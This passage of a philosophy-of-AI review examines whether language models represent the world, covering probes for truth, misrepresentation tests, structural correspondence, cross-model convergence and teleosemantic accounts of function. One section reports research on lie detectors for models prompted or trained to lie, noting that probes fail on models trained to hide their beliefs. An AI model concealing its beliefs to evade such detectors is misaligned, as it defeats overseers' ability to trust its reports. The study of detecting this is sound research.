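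The philosopher Dretske held that a state carries the information that a fly is present only if the probability of a fly, given the state, is 1. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a state cannot carry false information in this sense, so representing must be something other than carrying information. Dretske answered that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of a learning period, and can be wrong afterwards. Other theories also appeal to history, and count the frog's state as wrong about the bee if evolution selected that state for detecting flies.

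The same problem arises inside a language model. If a probe for latitude put the Falkland Islands near Scotland, the state it read could represent the wrong latitude, or it could correctly record the words that usually surround the islands' name.

### Repairing an error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the possibility of error into something researchers can test. Harding adds a third criterion to information and use, which is that the state should be able to misrepresent the feature. Millière and Buckner describe a version of the test for grammatical number:

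1. Find a wrong output. For example, a model reads "The key to the cabinets" and continues with "are".
2. Apply a probe for grammatical number, trained on other sentences. If it reads "singular", the state is probably right and the mistake arises elsewhere. If it reads "plural", go on.
3. Change the activation until the probe reads "singular", and leave the other information in it alone.
4. Let the model continue. If it now produces "is", there is evidence that a wrong state caused the wrong verb.

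Most of the interventions in the previous sections changed a working state to test whether the output would change as predicted. This test instead tries to correct an output that was already wrong. It is important to check whether the model's answer improves, because the probe may have misread a good state. If it did, changing the state to correct the probe's reading should not improve the answer.

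Harding's own example is hypothetical. BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. Let h be the activation and a(h) the edited version. When the right answer is certain, as it is here, Harding's conditions for a genuine correction reduce to

g(noun | a(h)) > g(noun | h), for every plausible probe g for parts of speech

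q(a(h)) ≈ q(h), for every plausible probe q for any other property

where g(noun | h) is the probability that probe g gives to "noun". Harding requires agreement among many probes because nobody knows how the later layers read the activation, and successful probes can only stand in for them. The second condition guards against an edit that repairs the output by changing something else. No experiment can check every probe or every property, so Harding suggests training several probes, choosing the properties that might matter, and comparing the side effects with those of random edits. The output must also improve in the expected way, which here means that BERT gives a higher probability to "grammatical".

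The test can also show that an error is not a misrepresentation. When an opponent forced chess models trained on large datasets into illegal moves, those moves were usually also illegal on the board that the probe decoded. The errors therefore did not usually come from a wrong board, at least in the layer that the researchers probed.

Passing the test doesn't solve the frog's problem, because the researcher has to decide in advance which outputs are wrong and which value of the state is right. Harding does this openly, by stipulating a task and a measure of success. A different measure can reverse the result. People sometimes write "The key to the cabinets are", and when they do, a model that predicts "are" is correct by the standard of pre-training. Changing its state to "singular" would fix the grammar but make the prediction worse. Millière and Buckner accordingly say that the test can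 be used only once a theory of content has supplied a standard of correctness.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria for representation, arguing that whether a state represents or misrepresents does not by itself explain a model's success or failure. It adds that tying the criteria to a task makes claims about representation less general. This is a reasonable objection to requiring an observed error before calling a state a representation, but researchers still need to say what would make the state wrong. A participant in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, complains that most interpretability research seems not to handle this difficulty.

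### Probes for truth

Truth is the hardest property to test in this way because it applies to statements on any subject, whereas latitude applies only to places. If a model marked each statement it processed as true or false, a wrong mark would be something like a false belief. Researchers could also use such marks to check whether a model was producing text it had internally marked as false.

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, each labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a LLaMA model of about 30 billion weights. On scientific facts, a subject they had left out of the training data, the probes were right 81–83% of the time, depending on the layer. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun"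 became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 53–60%.

The probes scored well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, which means they often classified a statement and its negation the same way. They had probably learned something that adding "not" doesn't change, such as how closely the words "earth", "orbit" and "sun" are associated.

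Burns and colleagues had tried to find truth without any labels. Their method, published in 2022, pairs each statement x with its negation and trains a probe p to minimise

(1 − p(x) − p(not x))² + min(p(x), p(not x))²

The first term is small when the two values add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. According to Levinstein and Herrmann, the probe was often more than 80% accurate and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, as though some models had the right answer internally while giving the wrong one. But accuracy was 62.1% on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the left-to-right design of the GPT series.

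Levinstein and Herrmann got between 50% and 57% on LLaMA, even though their probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly. The reason is easy to see. A probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it scores

(1 − 1 − 0)² + 0² = 0

which is the best possible result, and it has learned nothing about truth. In two of the three layers they tested, the probes did almost exactly this. Burns and colleagues had rescaled the activations to hide the difference between the two kinds of sentence, but the same rescaling didn't hide it here.

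Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler and less ambiguous statements, including negated ones. They obtained a direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. The two subjects share so little vocabulary that word associations are unlikely to explain the result.

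Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were detecting likely text instead of true text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country to which LLaMA-2 assigns the highest probability is France, which makes the sentence false. Across such negated statements, the correlation between probability and truth was −0.63. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such data, so the truth probes must have detected something other than likelihood.

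The researchers then used the directions to change whether the model labelled a statement true or false. Each prompt contained two labelled examples and a new statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:". They added θ to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it at the end of a true one. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled a false statement true as confidently as it labels a true statement true, or the reverse.

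| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The directions affect the model's outputs about truth, which is evidence that the model uses them. It is weaker evidence that they represent truth rather than likelihood, because the direction derived from likely text also worked surprisingly well. All the edited statements were un-negated statements about Spanish words, for which truth and probability correlate at 0.95. Negated statements, where truth and probability diverge, would have made a better test. The third row gives another reason for caution, because adding "smaller than" statements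 made the probes more accurate on Spanish words but made the edits to the 13B model less effective.

*Truth is Universal* later addressed the problem with negation by proposing a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. The earlier failure therefore looks like a fault in particular probes, and doesn't show that models lack a state for truth.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

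*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for comparing a model's internal state to a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet these conditions to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the state is usually right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend starting with simple matters, as someone interpreting an unknown language would start with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy. They rejected the alternative of requiring only that the state be reasonable given the training text, because researchers can rarely work out what a model should have concluded from most of the internet. They had considered it because a model trained on falsehoods might reasonably be wrong.

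Coherence requires a state to mark sentences as true or false consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the denial as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference. Researchers can check this even when they don't know the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state wouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. The probes that failed on negations didn't meet this condition. However, the method of Burns and colleagues shows that a probe can satisfy one simple rule of coherence while tracking only the word "not".

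The third condition, uniformity, is that one decoding method should work for every subject. If a direction meant "true" for cities and "false" for plants, researchers could not use it on a subject where they did not already know the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this partly as a practical requirement that better methods might make easier to meet. The evidence that models meet it is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that in the 13B version of LLaMA-2, the direction separating true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while the 70B version had a common direction for both.

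Use means that the state guides the model's output as a belief would. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should recommend something worse, such as a newspaper. This goes beyond the experiment on Spanish words, in which the model only labelled a statement. Use is also hard to test in general, because the effect of a belief depends on what else is guiding the model. For example, accurate beliefs help a system that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform.

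Herrmann and Levinstein think Harding's misrepresentation criterion is redundant here, because a state that represents truth can obviously be wrong by marking a false statement as true. That follows if the state does represent truth, but several other properties could produce nearly the same pattern of marks.

### True, widely believed or in character

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe meant to detect truth might instead detect a related property, such as being true and commonly believed, true and easy to verify online, or accepted by the scientific community. To label statements as true or false, researchers need ones whose truth or falsity is beyond dispute, and for those statements, being true usually coincides with having these other properties. Marks and Tegmark accept that their experiments cannot separate truth from "commonly believed".

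Well-known misconceptions could distinguish truth from popular opinion, because most people believe them, but not from what authoritative sources say. Researchers learned the right answers from those sources, and a model may well have been trained on the same ones.

There is a good reason for a text predictor to track something close to truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied a small model trained on sequences that contain two facts. With probability ρ, both facts are correct. Otherwise, a random choice among N possible answers fills each place. A reader who sees that the first fact is correct can then infer

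P(reliable sequence | first fact correct) = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Suppose half the sequences are reliable and the rest give random answers from 100 possibilities. If the first fact in a sequence is correct, the probability that the sequence is reliable is 0.5/0.505, or about 99%, so the reader should confidently expect the correct second answer. If the first fact is wrong, the sequence must be unreliable, and each possible second answer has a 1% chance. A model can therefore predict text better by tracking whether the text has been accurate so far. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a one-layer model does learn a truth direction and uses it to adjust its confidence. But a truth direction could also emerge when all the sequences were true, so the benefit of distinguishing reliable from unreliable text cannot be the whole explanation.

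This supports the idea that pre-training can favour a state that tracks truth, but "correct" in the experiment means consistent with the pairings in reliable sequences. If otherwise reliable books all repeated the same mistake, a model trained on them in this way would presumably mark the mistake as true.

Another possibility is that a state that seems to track truth may instead track what fits the current conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein left open how stable a belief-like state should be over time, because researchers had hardly measured this stability. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) have since measured it in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly with Gemma 3, a post-trained Google model with 27 billion weights. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and trained a probe to tell from the activation at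 "Yes" or "No" whether the answer was factual.

In a first experiment, a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers. After a few examples, the probe's readings reversed, and it classified false answers as factual. The probe may have learned which answer the situation called for. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day examples together, so that it had to find a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers in both.

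That direction also reversed in longer conversations. In one, which Gemma had not written, the AI speaker makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. After the researchers replayed this dialogue to Gemma, the probe's readings flipped for questions about chakras but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. Gemma's answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

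The stable readings on general facts could mean that the direction still tracks truth outside the disputed topic, or that it tracks what the current speaker would say, since even a chakra enthusiast would normally say that sound can't travel through a vacuum. Two other experiments favour the second interpretation. The readings swung back and forth with the speaker when the model read an argument between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, but hardly changed when the model had produced a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's states adapt to the role it is playing, and they resist describing this as a change in its beliefs.

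They tested few conversations and did not show that the direction they decoded affects the model's answers. In a separate experiment, they edited the model's activations just before it answered. An edit that pushed the model towards "yes" when there was no earlier conversation pushed it towards "no" after the conversation about chakras. The same edit still pushed it towards "yes" after a conversation about consciousness, so an edit that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

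Training a model to hide what it believes causes similar problems. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of which were probes. Across 31 models prompted to lie, all four worked better on the more capable ones. Cooney also tested them on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, judging belief from the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these models. The fourth detector, a judge that read this reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose reasoning showed their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

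Whether the reversed state in the chakra conversation is a misrepresentation depends on its function. If its function is to mark what is true, the state is wrong about chakras, and changing it back would correct the error. If its function is to mark what the current speaker would assert, the state is already right, and changing it back would make the model worse at continuing the conversation.

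## When a match between internal and external structure counts as representation

On some theories, a state gets its content partly from its place in a pattern, much as a dot on a map stands for Lyon partly because of where it lies among the other dots. These theories offer a way to explain error, since a dot can be in the wrong place. They also seem to suit text-only models, which never encounter the things their text describes. The word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is present, because people often write about coconuts when there are none nearby. But a model could still arrange its states in a pattern that mirrors how things in the world relate to each other. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks what else such a pattern would need to represent those things and not just the words for them.

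### Three cities and three vectors

Suppose a model computes the vectors (2, 1), (2, 5) and (2, 11) when it reads "Oslo", "Berlin" and "Rome".

| Pair | Distance between vectors | Distance between cities |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo and Berlin | 4 | about 840 km |
| Berlin and Rome | 6 | about 1,180 km |
| Oslo and Rome | 10 | about 2,010 km |

The distances come in the same order on both sides. A *structural correspondence* is a mapping f from internal states to outside things that preserves relations in this way. If R is a relation among the states and S a relation among the things, then

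R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds.

In the example, the relation is between pairs. One pair of vectors is closer together than another exactly when the first pair's cities are closer together than the second's.

Such a match is easy to find. Siblings aged 20, 24 and 30 are 4, 6 and 10 years apart, so the vectors match their ages even better than they match the cities. For any three vectors whose distances all differ, one of the six ways of pairing them with the cities puts the distances in the right order. Each distance is between two items and leaves out the third, so ranking the distances also ranks the items, and vectors can always be paired with cities of the same rank.

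In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general objection to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that we would then know little more than how many things there are, because any collection of the right size has any given structure under some relation. For example, someone could pair the vectors with the cities at random and define R(a, b) as "the city paired with a is further north than the city paired with b". This relation among the vectors matches the cities' north-to-south order exactly, whatever numbers the vectors contain.

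Researchers who study language models have much less freedom because they fix the mapping in advance, so that the vector for "Oslo" goes with Oslo, and look for simple relations such as distance or order along a direction. A good match for thousands of names is then unlikely to arise by chance. If they relax these limits, matches again become too easy to find. Sutter and colleagues proved that a complicated enough mapping can match almost any network to any algorithm. Even under strict limits, a match doesn't establish what the vectors represent, because vectors that match the layout of the cities also match anything else with that layout, such as a table of flight times.

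### Exploiting the match

For this reason, few defenders of structural theories think a match is enough. Most add that the system must *exploit* it. Williams quotes the philosophers Lee and Calder's summary of this consensus: the system has a task, the outcome depends on a component whose structure resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on how closely it resembles them.

A match between internal and external structure counts as representation only if the system responds to the internal relation. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to match some pattern in a person's surroundings. But nothing in the brain reacts to the shade of a neuron, so the shades represent nothing. The match must also help explain the system's success. Suppose a frog's brain does react to the distances between its patterns of activity, and these distances happen to match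 those between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog would catch just as many flies if the asteroids moved, so its brain doesn't represent them.

The standard example of an exploited match is the *place cells* of a rat. Each of these neurons in the hippocampus is active mainly when the rat is in one particular place. Cells for adjacent places have strong connections and tend to be active together, so the connections mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of how rats plan, the network runs "offline", without the rat visiting the places, and uses these connections to find the shortest route to a goal. If a strong connection joined the cells for two places with a wall between them, the rat would plan a route through the wall. The route would fail because the rat's internal map misrepresented the places as adjacent.

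Othello-GPT comes close to this case. Editing its internal board led it to predict moves that were illegal in the actual game, so its success depends on that internal board matching something external, though this could be a pattern in the list of moves rather than a board.

### What a text-only model could exploit

Williams considers two ways to explain a match without supposing that the model represents the world. The match might be a coincidence, or the model's states might match the statistics of text, which resemble the world because people write about it. On the second explanation, a model's states for "turquoise" and "navy" mirror how people use these words, and their resemblance to the colours themselves is a side effect. The second explanation is the more serious alternative because static word vectors pick up information about colours and places in much this way.

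A structural theory requires the model to respond to relations between activations, so intervening on a single activation isn't enough to show representation. Williams finds some evidence of this response in a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick of how models answer questions about capital cities. At certain layers, a model added a particular vector to its activation, which changed the answer it was about to give from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". These results suggest that models use a fairly constant offset between countries and capitals, although adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases and often made the right city more likely without making it the answer. The offset could mirror either the relation between a country and its capital or a relation between the words for them.

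On a structural theory, the match that counts among these is the one that explains the model's success. This creates a difficulty for text-only models. A rat succeeds by reaching food, but a text-only model receives and produces only text. Its successes therefore seem to be textual, and a match with the statistics of text would be enough to explain them.

Williams replies that the same output can succeed at one task and fail at another. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków but the news hardly spread, most people would go on writing that the capital was Warsaw. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming capitals but succeed at predicting text. Williams uses the model's training history to decide which task the model has. Pre-training rewards probable text, while training on human judgements can reward true answers.

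Even a model whose only task is to predict text might exploit a match between its internal structure and the world. It could work out which city is actually the capital as a step towards predicting the most probable word. If the passage is by someone who is bad at geography, the model could start from the right capital and then adjust its answer towards a likely mistake. It could also predict the next word directly from the preceding words, without working out the right capital. Since the task leaves both possibilities open, Williams proposes an experiment.

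Researchers could separately vary how well a model's activations match the world and how well they match the statistics of text, using cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could shift the activations to better fit either the actual pairs of countries and capitals or the common word pairs, and see which change helps the model more. For a model that has only been pre-trained, helping would mean raising the probability it assigns to what people actually write, whether or not it is true.

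Chen and colleagues ran part of this experiment in 2023 on two pre-trained models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used a probe to push the activation for a city's name towards or away from the activation that would fit the city's true coordinates. Pushing it away made the models much worse at completing sentences such as "Tokyo is located in the country of", while pushing it closer helped slightly. Williams points out that they scored the answers by whether they were true, although these models had learned only to predict text, and that they didn't test the match with word statistics for comparison. The test was also too easy because it asked only for the country. Places' coordinates vary mostly between countries, so a large enough push away from Tokyo's coordinates would probably take the activation out of the region for Japan. A model that only sorted cities by country would then make the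 same mistakes.

Williams concludes that real-world content in text-only models is a serious possibility that experiments have yet to confirm. Whether they can confirm it depends on how much the textual explanation covers. If it covers only simple counts of which words occur together, the proposed experiment could refute it. But it might cover the probability of every next word in every context. The most probable next word after "The capital of Australia is" is surely "Canberra", so this fuller structure already includes the facts about capitals. A pre-trained model succeeds, by definition, to the extent that it matches these probabilities, so it is hard to see how any experiment could then favour a real-world explanation over the textual one.

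A theorem in Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, shows how closely the two are connected. Let p be an encoding that gives each possible state of the world w an internal code, and let P(next | c, w) be the probability of the next token after context c if the world is in state w. The encoding allows the best possible predictions exactly when

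p(w₁) = p(w₂) implies P(next | c, w₁) = P(next | c, w₂) for almost every training context c.

An ideal encoding may give two states of the world the same code only if the difference between them doesn't affect the text. If Australia had made Sydney its capital, people would have written different sentences, so an ideal encoding must distinguish that possibility from the actual one. The theorem treats the code as a function of the world itself, whereas a real model has to work from text and may fall well short of the ideal. Still, the theorem suggests that the world and the statistics of text are not entirely separate candidates for what a model represents, because an ideal predictor's states would have to match the world, but only where the world affects what people write.

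### Comparing text models with image models

Models trained only on images offer another kind of structural evidence. If such a model arranges pictures of dogs, cats and cars much as a text-only model arranges descriptions of them, the shared pattern can't be just a peculiarity of text.

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) argues from comparisons between models that they must have learned something about what words refer to. The relations among one model's vectors can resemble the relations among another's, even though the vector for "dog" doesn't resemble a dog. If separate models trained on English and German have similar enough patterns of relations, an algorithm can align the patterns and produce a dictionary without seeing any translated words. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to other words.

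The three cities show how such an algorithm can work. Since only one of the six pairings preserves the order of the distances, someone who knew only the distances could work out which vector belonged to Oslo. Some pairing of three items always fits, so that fit is not evidence that the two patterns have a common source, but a good fit across thousands of words is very unlikely without one.

That is strong evidence that the match is not a coincidence, but much weaker evidence that the models' representations refer to things in the world. English and German speakers write about the same world, so their words relate to each other in similar ways, and an algorithm could align the two languages even if each model had learned only those relations. Similarly, a second dictionary would not have helped Harnad's learner of Chinese, because it would only have related words to other words.

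Aligning text with images would be more convincing, because cameras respond to the things themselves. But Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, note that attempts to do this without paired examples have succeeded only in restricted settings, such as sets of 100 image categories. Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection also still applies, since tying words to images only links one representation to another. Søgaard allows for this by distinguishing weak referential semantics, a relation to some representation of the world, from strong referential semantics, a relation to the world itself. He claims evidence only for the weak kind.

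Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a bolder claim. They propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised world in which each event has exactly one image and one caption. How often two events occur close together is then also how often their images do, and how often their captions do:

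P(image a, image b) = P(event a, event b) = P(caption a, caption b)

A system that gives similar vectors to things that occur together will therefore learn the same pattern from images as from captions. Real data don't meet the one-to-one assumption, because a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. It is also hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", as Huh and colleagues acknowledge.

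They tested the hypothesis on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they listed the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar. For each caption, they did the same with a language model. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

score = average over all items i of |Nᵢ(image) ∩ Nᵢ(text)| / 10

where Nᵢ is the list of ten neighbours for item i. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. The scores rose with the ability of the language model but reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

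### How much agreement survives

Part of the apparent convergence is an effect of scale. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that measures which compare all the similarities at once give even unrelated models a score above zero, and that this score rises with the length of the models' vectors. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Deeper models have more pairs, so they are more likely to produce a good match by chance.

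To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions among the images and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. If s is the real score and τ is a threshold that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

For example, a score of 0.4 falls to 0.14 if τ is 0.3. With one common global measure, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. When the match was measured by the overlap between lists of neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are close to which, but not on an overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and see it as refining the Platonic one.

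However, the global measures in this comparison depend on exact distances or similarities, while the lists of neighbours do not. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items into one network, and counts how many links two models share. Agreement on this measure also generally rose with model size, even after the correction. The paper then reduced the weight of links whose lengths differed between the models, by about 60% for a 10% difference. The scores fell to 39% of their previous value for neighbours and 35% for the network. Text and image models seem to agree on which things belong together, but much less on how far apart they are.

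Koepke and colleagues question whether vision and language models agree even on nearest neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be only loosely similar because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers searched 15 million items instead of 1,024, the overlap between the two models' neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still agreed well. The overlap between text and images stayed stable only when the lists of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved the agreement only up to 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions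 can't fully explain the disagreement.

When Koepke and colleagues measured ability by tests of knowledge and reasoning, they also found that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend by replacing the Wikipedia captions with detailed human-written descriptions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and the match with a vision model was 0.66, and still 0.59 after they shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length. The best pairs of text and image models had an overlap above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models trained on the same kind of data. But each test again used only 1,024 items, so these results don't explain the collapse in larger collections.

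### What convergence would show about content

If text and image models converged in every detail, coincidence would no longer be a plausible explanation, but the textual explanation would still be possible. On that explanation, the statistics of text mirror the world, so a model that matched only those statistics should also resemble a model trained on images.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between models can't solve the disjunction problem, because a state that two models share might represent dogs in both or "dog or horse" in both. Similar models can also both be wrong, just as two thermometers on the same sunny wall will show the same wrong air temperature. Models can even be similar when their subject isn't real, since a text model trained on *The Lord of the Rings* and an image model trained on the films might arrive at similar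 patterns.

Landau and Keren's requirements for representation are close to Williams's. Researchers would have to identify the states that carry content, trace how the rest of the model uses them, and show how they contribute to success and failure at a task. An alignment score establishes none of this, and the model might not use the matching relations in the layers that match best.

The link between alignment and test scores comes closest to showing that success depends on the match. Herbst and colleagues found that alignment had a correlation of 0.73 with performance on science questions but no significant correlation with performance on math problems, as one might expect if the match reflects knowledge of the world rather than general ability. But these correlations are across models that also differ in size and training. To show that a model exploits the match, researchers would have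 to improve or degrade the match within a single model and see whether its performance changes.

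## Whether training gives internal states the function of tracking the world

Researchers running such an experiment would have to decide what counts as good performance, which depends on whether the model's task is to predict text or to give true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the answer in how the model was trained. On their view, a state is supposed to track something if training preserved the state because it tracked that thing.

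### Functions that come from selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the selected-effects theory of functions to explain how an internal state can be wrong. On this theory, a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping by earlier hearts kept animals alive, which is part of why hearts exist today. A function doesn't require anyone to have intended it. A heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, so it can fail. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but that isn't their function, so a heart that pumped silently would not be failing.

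Teleosemantics applies the same idea to information. A state represents a condition if it has the function of carrying information about that condition. It misrepresents when it occurs without the condition, as when a frog's fly detector responds to a bee.

Philosophers disagree about which part of the history matters most. Ruth Millikan distinguishes the producer of a sign from its consumer, and derives the content from what the consumer needs. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter by David Papineau, applies this to monkeys that run up trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The first call means "leopard" because running up a tree is the right response to a leopard. Karen Neander puts more weight on what the producing mechanism was selected to respond to. A toad's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, so on Neander's view its state represents those things,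 although the toad needs food. According to Williams, Nicholas Shea allows three processes to determine what counts as success: natural selection, contributing to the persistence of a single system, and learning from feedback.

For a language model, the relevant process is learning from feedback. Training repeatedly adjusts one set of weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, the measure of error. Because it does not breed many variants and keep the fittest, Dalla Riva treats the training of a single model as development, and looks for Darwinian selection only among whole models, which developers copy, modify or abandon. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not need the Darwinian comparison, only the claim that training preserves some internal states because of what those states contribute. On Shea's theory, an animal's habit gets a function in the same way if rewards have stabilised it. Cojocariu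 (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion but grants that training involves genuine selection, so the dispute is over what training selects for.

Selection also can't give a state the function of tracking the world unless the system uses that state. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics assumes a system that already uses its states in an organised way, and explains only what those states represent. Interventions on a language model's internal states provide independent evidence of such use.

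### The causal route through human text

In the final version of their argument, published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions. A state must stand in an appropriate causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

For the first condition, they appeal to the people who write the training text, since what fires are like partly determines what people write about fire. Even word order can reflect the world, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", which lists events in the order they happened. A model trained on such text is another link in a chain of testimony, like the one that lets most people talk about enriched uranium.

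Cojocariu accepts that this chain exists but denies that it is the kind of relation that makes teleosemantics plausible for animals. When a fly leaves a frog's field of view, the frog's detector stops responding. A model's states for "fire" have fires among their remote causes, but no fire controls them. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because outside is now a lethal vacuum. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air, and this changes only when a later model is trained on the settlers' writing.

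The Mars case shows that the model's states change only when the text does, which doesn't rule out that they were about the world. Someone relying on an old guidebook may also recommend a café that has closed, and the mistake is still about the café. Teleosemantics predicts such errors whenever conditions change after selection. A person's memory of a distant town doesn't change as the town changes, either. Cojocariu could reply that people who acquire such memories have spent their lives encountering things directly, which a text-only model has never done. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge this difference, but it matters only if every representation needs direct contact somewhere in its background, which their two conditions do not require.

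### The argument from post-training

Carrying information about the world is an easier condition for internal states to meet than having the *function* of carrying it. To show that some states have this function, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions this prediction serves, which could include describing the world accurately. Their main argument is that post-training can establish such an ultimate function.

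They use direct preference optimisation as their example. A judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the more accurate one. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

−log σ( β [ log(P(a)/P₀(a)) − log(P(b)/P₀(b)) ] )

where a is the preferred answer and b the rejected one, P is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. The quantity falls as the model shifts probability from b to a. If a state that carries information about the world helped the model produce a, training tends to preserve or strengthen it. On this argument, the state then has the function of tracking the relevant part of the world, because it survived by helping the model give accurate answers.

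A model that often invents facts can still have states with the function of tracking the world, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. But Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the argument covers only subjects on which the judges rewarded accuracy.

A model's state for a town may have the function of tracking where the town is even if no judge ever asked about it. Millikan's account of honeybees suggests how. A bee's dance shows other bees where to find nectar, and it has a content even when it points to a spot that no bee has signalled before, because selection shaped the general mechanism that matches dances to places. If post-training similarly preserves a general mechanism for placing towns, the model's state for an obscure town can be right or wrong even if that town never came up.

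#### Is post-training too small a change?

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should determine whether a model has content. Pre-training accounts for most of what makes these models impressive, and GPT-3 could hold a conversation before any fine-tuning. If the models' performance is the reason people ask whether they represent anything, the answer should depend on the main source of that performance.

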